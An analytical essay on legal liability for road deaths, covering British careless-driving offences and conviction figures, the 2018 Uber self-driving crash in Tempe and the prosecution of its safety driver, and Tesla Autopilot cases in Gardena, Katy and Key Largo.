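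New York's highest court threw out Brett Cabrera's homicide convictions because it did not find his misjudgement of a bend blameworthy enough, a question a British jury would not have had to consider. RoadPeace describes a similar crash, in which a 21-year-old who admitted speeding coasted down a steep, winding hill, lost control and killed three friends. Prosecutors charged him with causing death by dangerous driving, but the court convicted him of causing death by careless driving and jailed him for ten months.

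Another offence that took effect in 2008, causing death by driving while unlicensed or uninsured, came closer to strict liability. As written, the statute did not require any fault in the driving itself. The UK Supreme Court narrowed the offence in *R v Hughes* (2013). A man who had taken heroin veered across the road into an uninsured driver's camper van and died. The court held that the uninsured driver had not caused the death, because there was nothing wrong with his driving.

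The line between careless and dangerous driving is often unclear. Beard lists driving while distracted by a phone as a typical example of dangerous driving, and running a red light by mistake as an example of careless driving. But a driver may run a red light by mistake because he is looking at his phone. RoadPeace complains that prosecutors have no guidelines for deciding when the same action is dangerous and when it is careless.

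Both tests also depend on an imaginary driver, and most of the people who decide how he would behave are drivers themselves. Sally Kyd, a law professor at the University of Leicester, discusses the boundary in Project EDWARD's *Professor Sally Kyd, University of Leicester* (2026), an interview whose introduction describes her research as challenging long-held assumptions about what makes a driver competent and careful. In *Will new rules for drivers in England prevent deaths on the road?* (2026), Kyd writes that society seems to accept the risks of car travel, and cites the transport secretary's remark that nobody would accept four deaths a day on trains or planes. If jurors accept those risks too, they will expect less of the imaginary driver, and driving that is far below a strict standard may be only a little below theirs.

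### What happened after 2008

Prosecutors started using the offence quickly. In England and Wales, they brought 285 cases in 2010, the peak year, and 2,072 in total by the end of 2017, according to RoadPeace. The total counts defendants, though RoadPeace treats it as the number of deaths. One crash can kill several people, so the two may differ. The offence featured in 18% of fatal collisions in both 2010 and 2012.

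| | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal collisions | 2,481 | 1,555 | 1,449 | 1,444 |
| Prosecutions for death by dangerous driving | 276 | 196 | 144 | 225 |
| Prosecutions for death by careless driving | 0 | 285 | 234 | 237 |
| Convictions for either offence | 233 | 392 | 310 | 380 |
| Convictions as a share of fatal collisions | 9% | 25% | 21% | 26% |
| Prison sentences for either offence | 214 | 185 | 160 | 233 |

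Between 2007 and 2017, convictions rose by 63%, although fatal collisions fell sharply. The number of drivers sent to prison rose by only 9%. So the main effect was to convict more drivers of causing a death, without sending most of them to prison.

The figures are not good evidence that the offence made anyone drive more carefully. Most of the fall in fatal collisions came between 2007 and 2010. It began before the offence existed and coincided with a recession. The number of fatal collisions then barely changed over the next seven years, when prosecutions were common.

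Even with the lower threshold, many drivers escaped conviction. A lorry driver killed Hilary Lee, a cyclist. Police estimated that she had been visible to him for 17 seconds, but he said he had not seen her. The court acquitted him of causing death by careless driving. In New York's *Munise* case, by comparison, an appeals court dismissed the charges against a truck driver who had allegedly had 10 to 18 seconds to brake. British police took no action against a driver who hit the cyclist Michael Mason from behind on a well-lit London street. Supporters paid for a private prosecution, which also ended in an acquittal.

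### Were dangerous drivers charged with less?

Prosecutions for causing death by dangerous driving fell from 266 in 2008 to 144 in 2013, and Cycling UK argued that the new offence had in effect moved the line between careless and dangerous driving. But fatal collisions also fell by about a third over the same period, so prosecutions as a share of fatal collisions fell only from 12% to 10%. Prosecutions rose again to 229 by 2016, after prosecutors revised their guidance in 2013 to say that the driver's own view of the consequences did not matter.

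Court records contain better evidence that prosecutors reduced charges later. Serious cases start in a magistrates' court and go to the Crown Court for trial. According to RoadPeace, magistrates sent 2,273 cases of causing death by dangerous driving to the Crown Court between 2007 and 2017, but the Crown Court recorded only 1,981, which is 292 (13%) fewer. For the careless offence, the Crown Court recorded 309 more cases than magistrates had sent. The most likely explanation is that many of the missing dangerous-driving cases became careless-driving cases on the way. RoadPeace calls the evidence only suggestive, because the records contain mistakes and cases can run from one year into the next.

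Kyd, then publishing as Sally Cunningham, had reached a different conclusion in 2013 after reading files from three police areas and interviewing practitioners. She found that prosecutors were not generally downgrading cases, although they had accepted a plea to the careless offence in three of the 19 dangerous-driving cases she examined (16%). Nineteen cases are too few to give a precise rate, but hers is close to RoadPeace's. Kyd and RoadPeace seem to disagree mainly about how many reduced charges amount to a problem.

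The outcomes of some cases are hard to defend. A man in a BMW sports car accelerated out of a roundabout, lost control and killed Mary Daly, aged 80, on the pavement. On the day his trial for causing death by dangerous driving was due to start, prosecutors accepted a guilty plea to causing death by careless driving. He received 160 hours of community service and a one-year driving ban. Such a plea spares the family a trial and makes a conviction certain, which may be why prosecutors accept it.

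Scotland's figures suggest that prosecutors were choosing the lesser charge from the outset. Between 2007–08 and 2014–15, prosecutions for causing death by dangerous driving fell from 29 to seven, or from 11% of fatal collisions to 4%, while prosecutions for the careless offence rose to 43. The numbers are small, and the dangerous-driving share had risen back to 7% by 2016–17.

### Sentences

Sentencing guidelines published in 2008 recommended a community order, such as unpaid work, for a death caused by momentary inattention with no aggravating factors. For driving "not far short of dangerous", they recommended a starting point of 15 months in prison. Judges became harsher over the following decade. They jailed 19% of the drivers they sentenced for the offence in 2010 and 32% in 2017. Suspended prison sentences, which offenders serve only if they break the terms, rose from 19% to 41% of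 the total, and community sentences fell from 67% to 25%.

RoadPeace found no evidence of excessive sentencing, but it campaigns for tougher treatment of drivers and so was not especially likely to find any. It also concedes that only a detailed study of case files could show whether anyone went to prison for a momentary lapse. Still, its figures suggest that such cases were uncommon, since about two thirds of convicted drivers avoided immediate custody even in 2017.

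Prison may become rarer for this offence. Since March 2026, judges have been able to suspend sentences of up to three years instead of two (Clyde & Co, *The impact of extending suspended sentence eligibility on serious driving offences*, 2026). Fewer than 2% of the sentences in RoadPeace's review were longer than three years, so judges can now suspend nearly any sentence they are likely to give for it.

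### Convictions per 100 deaths

According to Parallel Parliament's *Sentencing Bill Debate* (2025), the Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty told the House of Commons that there were 380 convictions for causing death by driving in 2024. Of these, 202 were for dangerous driving, 150 for careless driving and 23 for careless driving under the influence of drink or drugs. The other five were for driving while disqualified, unlicensed or uninsured.

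In 2024, 1,602 people died on British roads, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025). UKROEd's *DfT data highlights role for driver education under new strategy* (2026) gives 1,556 for 2025. In 2024 there were 9.4 convictions for the careless offence per 100 deaths (150 ÷ 1,602 × 100), and 23.7 for all the offences together. The convictions cover only England and Wales, but the deaths include Scotland's. Excluding Scotland, which has roughly a tenth of the deaths, raises the ratios to about 10 and 26.

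This does not mean that three in four guilty drivers escape conviction, because many of the dead were drivers who had caused their own crashes, and in other cases nobody was at fault. One conviction can also cover several deaths, and a driver convicted in 2024 may have killed someone in 2022. Nobody can subtract the blameless cases, because the police collision data do not attribute cause, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Dangerous Driving* (2024).

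Dividing convictions by prosecutions, the usual way to calculate a conviction rate, doesn't work here either. The AA's *Drivers in court 2024* reproduces an official warning against it. The courts database counts prosecutions and convictions separately, and a defendant's prosecution and conviction can be recorded in different years or under different offences. In 2016 the "conviction rate" for causing death by careless driving was 105%, probably because some convicted drivers had originally faced the dangerous-driving charge.

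### Moral luck and the driving licence

According to the AA, courts convicted 15,901 people of ordinary careless driving in 2024, an offence that does not carry a prison sentence. The 150 convicted of causing death by careless driving could have received up to five years in prison, though some of them had probably driven no worse than those convicted of the lesser offence. The philosopher Bernard Williams named this problem "moral luck" in 1976. A driver controls how carefully he drives but not whether a pedestrian is in the way when he looks away from the road. If blame should depend only on what people control, the death should not increase his punishment.

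With a higher threshold, the unlucky driver would at least have done something most people avoid, though luck would still matter, since a grossly negligent driver can also miss everyone. Because the offence requires only carelessness, the argument about luck applies to nearly everyone who drives. In the Commons debate, Graham Stuart, another Conservative, said few people could claim never to have driven carelessly. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, objected to a proposed lifetime driving ban for anyone who causes a death by careless driving, because someone whose attention lapsed at 19 would still be unable to drive at 55.

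Obese-Jecty had proposed the ban after a van driver killed Mike Gough, a cyclist, while trying to pass him near Huntingdon. The driver pleaded guilty to causing death by careless driving and received a suspended one-year sentence, 250 hours of unpaid work and a two-year driving ban. Obese-Jecty replied to Russell that driving is a privilege and losing it is only an inconvenience, whereas death is final. He doubted that anyone would return a shotgun licence to a person who had carelessly killed somebody. RoadPeace similarly argues in *Effective sentencing* that driving should be treated as a licensed activity rather than a right for life.

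The shotgun comparison is a good reason to demand more care from drivers and to take licences away, but it doesn't answer the objection about luck. Someone who fires carelessly into a crowd and misses should lose his gun too. If driving is a licensed danger, careless drivers should face bans whether or not they kill, but that is no reason to imprison only those who do. Other campaigners want longer sentences. In the parliamentary petition *We call for harsher sentencing for causing death by careless driving*, Muskett asks for the maximum to rise from five years to 20.

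Cycling UK's position fits the licensing argument better. It wants courts to consider substantial driving bans, and does not advocate long prison sentences for lapses by generally responsible drivers. A ban of at least a year is mandatory for causing death by careless driving, with exceptions meant to be very limited, yet about 21% of drivers sentenced for the offence in 2015 kept their licences.

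## Tempe, 2018: the safety driver charged and Uber not

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV under the control of Uber's experimental software killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, employed by Uber as a safety driver to watch the automated driving system and take over if it failed. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide but never charged Uber.

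### The last six seconds

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The investigators had the car's data and video from a camera facing Vasquez. The software detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet ahead and tracked her until the impact, but never recognised her as a pedestrian.

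| Seconds before impact | The software's classification and prediction | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down, as she has been since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
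| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; collision imminent; one-second pause begins | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Pause ends; an alert sounds; the car plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
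| 0.02 | Software disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's movement from its classification and past positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it classified the person as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their movement.

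By the time the software determined that she was in the car's path, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies, so that the software could rule out a false alarm or the safety driver could take over. The car did not alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, although hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

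The Volvo also had automatic emergency braking, which Uber had arranged to switch off whenever its software was driving. Both companies said the systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a track with a dummy and a bicycle. The standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

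Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her video-streaming account was playing a television show for the whole trip.

The dashboard video made the road look darker than it was. Herzberg seems to appear out of the dark in it, and Tempe's police chief said early on that the crash would have been difficult to avoid. But when police tested the visibility at night, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, though the driver knew what to look for.

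### The Board's finding

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. The Board also named five contributing factors. Three were Uber's poor procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers, and inadequate measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. The Board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture at Uber. The other two were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

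The Board does not assign legal fault, and its "probable cause" is different from the probable cause that a grand jury needs to indict. Visual Expert, a website about human factors, calls the Board's focus on Vasquez surprising, given what the Board accepted about the causes of her inattention. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, went further in *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, writing that her conduct "barely cracked" the Board's top ten concerns, since it first appears as the ninth of 19 findings. But the Board did not rank its findings by importance, as shown by its second finding, that the emergency services responded promptly.

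### The settlement, the charge and the plea

Uber settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash. Kratter and Morrison suspect that it paid quickly to keep damaging documents out of a civil case. They may be right, but Uber also had a weak defence. Vasquez was working for Uber at the time, so the family could probably have won without proving anything about the software.

The criminal case moved more slowly. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it referred the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County to consider other charges and recommended that an expert determine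 what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

Polk wrote this in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. By the time the Board criticised Uber's staffing and oversight, the case was back with Maricopa's prosecutors, who could handle it only because Uber was no longer a suspect. If they had wanted to reconsider Uber, they would have had the same conflict of interest again and would probably have had to refer the case elsewhere. Polk's letter did not prevent them from doing so, but they did not charge the company.

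A grand jury indicted Vasquez in August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty the following month, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Streetsblog NYC's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that safety advocates objected to prosecutors charging only the person behind the wheel. Her lawyers asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. They said the jurors had indicted her "by the slimmest of margins" without hearing that Uber had disabled the Volvo's braking or that Uber's software did not account for jaywalkers.

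The case ended without a trial on 28 July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) leaves the offence "undesignated", which meant it could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

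Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, not just the criminal negligence in the original charge, but it does not require a death. (ACSH's *Patty the Pedestrian vs. Sandy the Self-Driving Car* calls the offence "reckless endangerment".) Prosecutors therefore no longer had to prove that Vasquez had caused Herzberg's death, and no jury heard evidence about how far Uber had caused it.

### Was Vasquez criminally negligent?

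To convict Vasquez of negligent homicide, prosecutors would have had to prove that her inattention was gross and that it caused Herzberg's death.

Causation was easier to prove than her lawyers suggested. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. Kratter and Morrison calculated only 1.8 seconds by subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds between the bend and the impact. The Board's lower figure seems to rest on the same subtraction. That method understates the time available, because a braking car would have taken longer than 3.9 seconds to reach Herzberg. Comparing distances avoids the error. The car was 243 feet away and travelling at about 66 feet per second. With the braking that police measured, it could have stopped in about 73 feet, which leaves 170 feet, or 2.6 seconds, in which to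 react. Slowing down without stopping might also have given Herzberg time to get out of the way.

Whether Vasquez's inattention was gross depends partly on whom she is compared with. Kratter and Morrison argued that the grand jury should have compared her with another person monitoring an automated vehicle, not with an ordinary driver. They were probably right about the law, since the test refers to a reasonable person in the same situation. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and after that many trips even a reasonable safety driver's mind might well wander.

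But watching a television show is different from letting one's mind wander. Vasquez put a phone in the console before she left the garage, and if the prosecutors were right, she watched it on and off for the whole trip. She would then have made the blameworthy choice in advance, like a driver who sets off exhausted. Her case is closer to that of Gregory Andriotis, who read spreadsheets on a Florida interstate, than to that of Robert Queeman, whose inattention Texas prosecutors could not explain.

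Her lawyers disputed this account. They told the court that she had been looking at a work phone on her right knee, which showed a messaging program for Uber employees, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, she was much less at fault, though Uber's rules banned phone use in general. But she had told the NTSB that her own phone was in her purse, the work phone was on the passenger seat, and she was using the tablet on which safety drivers logged events. The tablet recorded no input from her at that time. A jury could reasonably have convicted her if it accepted the prosecution's account, but probably should not have if it accepted her lawyers'.

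### What prosecutors would have had to prove against Uber

It would not have been hard to show that Uber was negligent in the civil sense. Its safety drivers routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber used motorised dummies to train drivers to expect them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, yet its software still did not properly allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber originally put two employees in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. In the autumn of 2017 it cut this to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras recorded the safety drivers, but Uber seldom checked the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

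Within nine months of the crash, Uber had put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that warned safety drivers who looked away for several seconds, and changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on. Under Judge Hand's formula, the burden of these precautions was small compared with the risk of killing someone.

A gross departure from reasonable care is harder to show. The engineers included the one-second pause because a car that brakes hard for nothing is also dangerous. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the Board did not say that false alarms had caused the collisions. The Uber car hit something in only two, a bollard in one and a parked car in the other. Arizona required no safety plan or testing permit. Fortune (2019)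 reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two safety drivers, which is useful evidence against Uber but does not establish a legal standard.

Uber's decision to use one safety driver is the best candidate for gross negligence. All the engineering compromises relied on the driver paying attention, and Uber knew that some drivers did not. There may also have been evidence of recklessness. Executives ignored detailed warnings from Uber's safety team before the crash, according to an email obtained by the news site The Information and described by Gizmodo.

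Prosecutors would then have had to attribute the fault to the company. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-305. Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions*, they would most likely have had to show that Uber's directors or a "high managerial agent" had engaged in, authorised or "recklessly tolerated" the criminal conduct. (Other places use different rules.)

Prosecutors could have argued that Uber's managers recklessly tolerated phone use by safety drivers, which would have made the evidence against Vasquez part of the case against Uber. But Uber had dismissed or retrained every driver it caught using a phone, which suggests that it did not tolerate this. It had never disciplined Vasquez, and had given her a performance reward in late 2017.

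The alternative was to show that a senior manager had been criminally negligent, for example by removing the second employee. Arizona's courts had already accepted this kind of argument in a case about deaths in a sewage tank. According to PastPaperHero's *State v. Far W. Water & Sewer, Inc*, the appeal judges upheld the company's convictions because jurors could attribute the criminal negligence of its president and a supervisor to the company.

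The hardest element to prove would have been a gross failure by one senior person. The engineers who designed the pause were probably not senior enough, and the executive who approved the smaller crews may not have known how the software behaved in an emergency. The statute requires fault among an organisation's leaders, but the Board criticised the organisation as a whole. The sewage case also involved workplace safety rules that specified what precautions the company had to take, whereas Arizona had almost no rules for testing automated vehicles.

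Legal scholars disagree about the result. Phillip Morgan, in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, thinks it unlikely that anyone at Uber apart from the driver committed a crime. Stamp (2024), in *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, argues that prosecutors should have charged Uber with negligent homicide. If they had, an acquittal seems more likely than a conviction, but given the evidence of bad management, Polk's "no basis" is hard to accept without an explanation.

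### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) offers a theory of why blame falls on people like Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

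One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, and the indicator the operators relied on was misleading. By contrast, operators largely escaped blame for the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known.

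Elish published her article before prosecutors charged Vasquez, and the outcome fits Elish's prediction. Her explanation fits less well, because Vasquez had more control than it assumes. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with bad information, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a brake pedal. Elish's theory is therefore a stronger argument against blaming only Vasquez than against blaming her at all.

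Experiments partly support the theory. In one set, published in 2020 as *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues had participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a main driver and a standby driver shared control. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

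Later studies found the opposite bias. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, published in 2022, Peng Liu and Yong Du ran four experiments with 1,045 participants, describing equivalent crashes in partly automated cars caused by either the human or the automation. Participants judged the crashes caused by automation more harshly, assigned more blame to the automation and its creators, and thought the victims of those crashes deserved more compensation. Awad himself, with Matija Franklin and David Lagnado, reported in 2021 that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes in the same situations.

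These results conflict less than they seem to. The later studies mostly compare a human's failure with a machine's, while Awad's first paper also covers cases in which both fail, as in Tempe. That paper is therefore the closest match, and it supports Elish. But the participants were judging short, invented stories, and they could blame a machine. A prosecutor cannot charge software, and Arizona's statute made Uber harder to prosecute than Vasquez, so even unbiased prosecutors might have charged only her.

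### The duty Vasquez accepted

At the sentencing hearing, the prosecutor Tiffany Brady said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. This is a strong reply to Elish, because Uber paid Vasquez to be the backup, gave her three weeks of training that covered jaywalkers and the system's limitations, and told her not to use a phone. A private motorist who trusts a driver-assistance system too much has usually had no such training.

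Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, answered that Uber never told her that it had disabled the Volvo's emergency braking or that its software could not anticipate jaywalkers. Not knowing this would matter if she had been watching the road and had waited for the car to brake. It does little to excuse her for not watching, since a safety driver is there to handle failures that nobody has predicted.

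A better answer is that Uber changed the job. When Vasquez started training, a colleague would have sat beside her, able to see both the road and the phone. Uber switched her to working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash. She accepted the job, which is a good reason to hold her responsible for watching television, if she did, but does not excuse the managers who had her work alone.

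## Tesla's driver assistance: drivers prosecuted, the manufacturer sued

Uber trained and paid Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment over the Tempe crash, to monitor a self-driving car. Tesla buyers can take on a similar task without training. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, steers within a lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Tesla also sells a more sophisticated system, Full Self-Driving, and tells drivers to supervise both. Prosecutors have charged drivers over fatal crashes in Gardena, California, and Katy, Texas. A civil jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a third crash, in Key Largo, Florida.

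### Gardena: supervising counts as driving

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. In October 2021, prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022), in *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash involving Autopilot*, reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash in which the driver was using a partly automated driving system.

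The charging documents did not mention Autopilot, although the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, confirmed that it had been on. Prosecutors did not need to mention it, because a person using driver assistance decides when to switch it on, can override it at any moment with the wheel or the pedals, and is the only one in the car who can obey the traffic laws. NHTSA said that no vehicle on sale could drive itself and that every state held the human driver responsible. Riad was therefore legally the driver, and prosecutors could treat the case like any other red-light crash.

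Drivers who supervise an automated system do commit a different kind of fault. Someone who speeds through a red light in an ordinary car is pressing the accelerator, whereas Riad's fault may have been failing to stop the car from speeding through. New York's courts require more than a failure to notice a hazard, so they might have found it harder to treat that fault as criminal. California's test of gross negligence, based on what a reasonable person would have realised, applies more easily to an inattentive supervisor.

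Riad pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, so the case was not decided by a jury. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but in June 2023 a judge gave him probation. The district attorney's office said the plea deal took account of all the evidence, but did not say whether Autopilot had counted in Riad's favour. Lorena Ochoa, Alcazar Lopez's estranged wife and the mother of his three children, thought both Riad and Tesla deserved harsher consequences, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023).

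Riad also had to pay the families just over $23,000 in restitution. Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* notes that the court announced this on the day Tesla recalled more than two million cars to improve how Autopilot checks that drivers are paying attention. Both families' suits against Riad and Tesla were still pending. Donald Slavik, a lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family, said the recall would probably have prevented the crash if it confined Autopilot to controlled-access highways, which it did not.

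### Katy: conflicting accounts

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, near Houston, and killed Martha Avila, 76. On 1 July, police arrested the driver, Michael Butler, 44, on a charge of manslaughter (Hutchinson, *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman*, 2026). He appeared before a judge the next day, and the court set a bond (ABC7 Chicago, *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman*, 2026).

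Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) gives Butler's account, the details in the arrest affidavit and Tesla's response. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* summarises the finding the NTSB later released.

| Who | Their account |
|---|---|
| Butler | He told police that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode, and told paramedics that it was on "Autopilot". He was delivering food, changed the music on the touchscreen and "passed out". He denied having felt ill. |
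| Police, in the affidavit | The car reached 73 mph, more than double the limit. Nobody used the brake in the last minute. Butler had no alcohol or common street drugs in his system. |
| Tesla | Elon Musk, the chief executive, said that a car in Full Self-Driving mode drives slowly on neighbourhood streets. A software vice-president said that Butler overrode the system by flooring the accelerator. |
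| NTSB | The driver fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot. |

These accounts can be reconciled. According to court documents cited by ABC7 Chicago, the override came only seconds before the crash, so Butler may have been using the system for most of the trip and may honestly remember nothing after that.

The pedal record also does not show why the accelerator was pressed, which is the most important question. Butler could have fainted with his foot on the accelerator, mistaken it for the brake, or sped up on purpose. Manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, and a man who faints without warning is not aware of any danger. Pressing the wrong pedal by mistake would also be a good answer to a charge of recklessness, though it is no defence to dangerous driving in Britain. Butler's statement that he had not felt ill may help him, because it suggests that he did not ignore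 any warning signs, but it also makes a sudden faint harder to believe.

Avila's family sued both Butler and Tesla within a week of the crash, alleging that the driver-assistance system was defective (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The override is a serious problem for their claim against Tesla, but the Key Largo case suggests that the claim may still succeed.

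### Key Largo: the crash

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with little lighting. Autopilot limited itself to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, which stopped the cruise control from braking but left the car steering itself. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

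McGee told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not apply its emergency brakes.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. McGee was not a defendant. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out these facts and both sides' arguments. In it, Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims a jury should hear.

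Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that Benavides was the first case in which the victim was outside the car. That made it harder for Tesla to win by blaming the driver. McGee, the driver, had accepted Autopilot's terms and ignored its warnings, but the victims, Benavides and Angulo, had done neither.

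### Was Autopilot defective?

Under Florida's product liability law, a design is defective if, in any foreseeable use, it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It can also be defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. This second test resembles Judge Hand's weighing of precautions against risk. The plaintiffs made three main criticisms of the design.

The first was that Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for. Tesla's manual said Autopilot's steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet McGee could activate it on Card Sound Road. General Motors already restricted its rival system, Super Cruise, to suitable roads by "geofencing", or using the car's location to decide where a feature will work.

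The plaintiffs also argued that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It checked for hands on the steering wheel, and a driver who ignored repeated warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled automatic steering for the rest of the trip. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On the night of the crash he had already had one strikeout, and one more warning chime would have brought another. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, said Tesla could have locked such drivers out for a week.

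Finally, the plaintiffs said that a car that had detected the Tahoe should have braked or sounded an alarm. Tesla replied that its emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one, and that no car in 2019 would have stopped.

The lockout argument seems the strongest to me on engineering grounds, because a lockout needed only a software change and Tesla's records showed that the existing penalty was not working on McGee.

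The evidence on causation is weaker. Moore conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had at the same junction. The plaintiffs' other main expert, Mary Cummings, thought that McGee had taken the risk because he trusted the car to make up for his inattention, but admitted that any claim about what he would have done without Autopilot was speculative.

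Tesla argued that McGee was therefore the only legal cause of the crash. Bloom disagreed, reasoning that McGee could admit to driving unsafely without bearing all the blame, especially as he had testified that he was counting on Autopilot to prevent a crash (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). If Tesla could foresee that drivers would trust the system too much, a driver who did so would not break the causal link.

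This reasoning may help Avila's family, since McGee had also overridden part of the system with the accelerator. But McGee pressed the pedal no more than 20% of the way down, and the car kept steering, whereas Butler pressed it to the floor, according to the NTSB.

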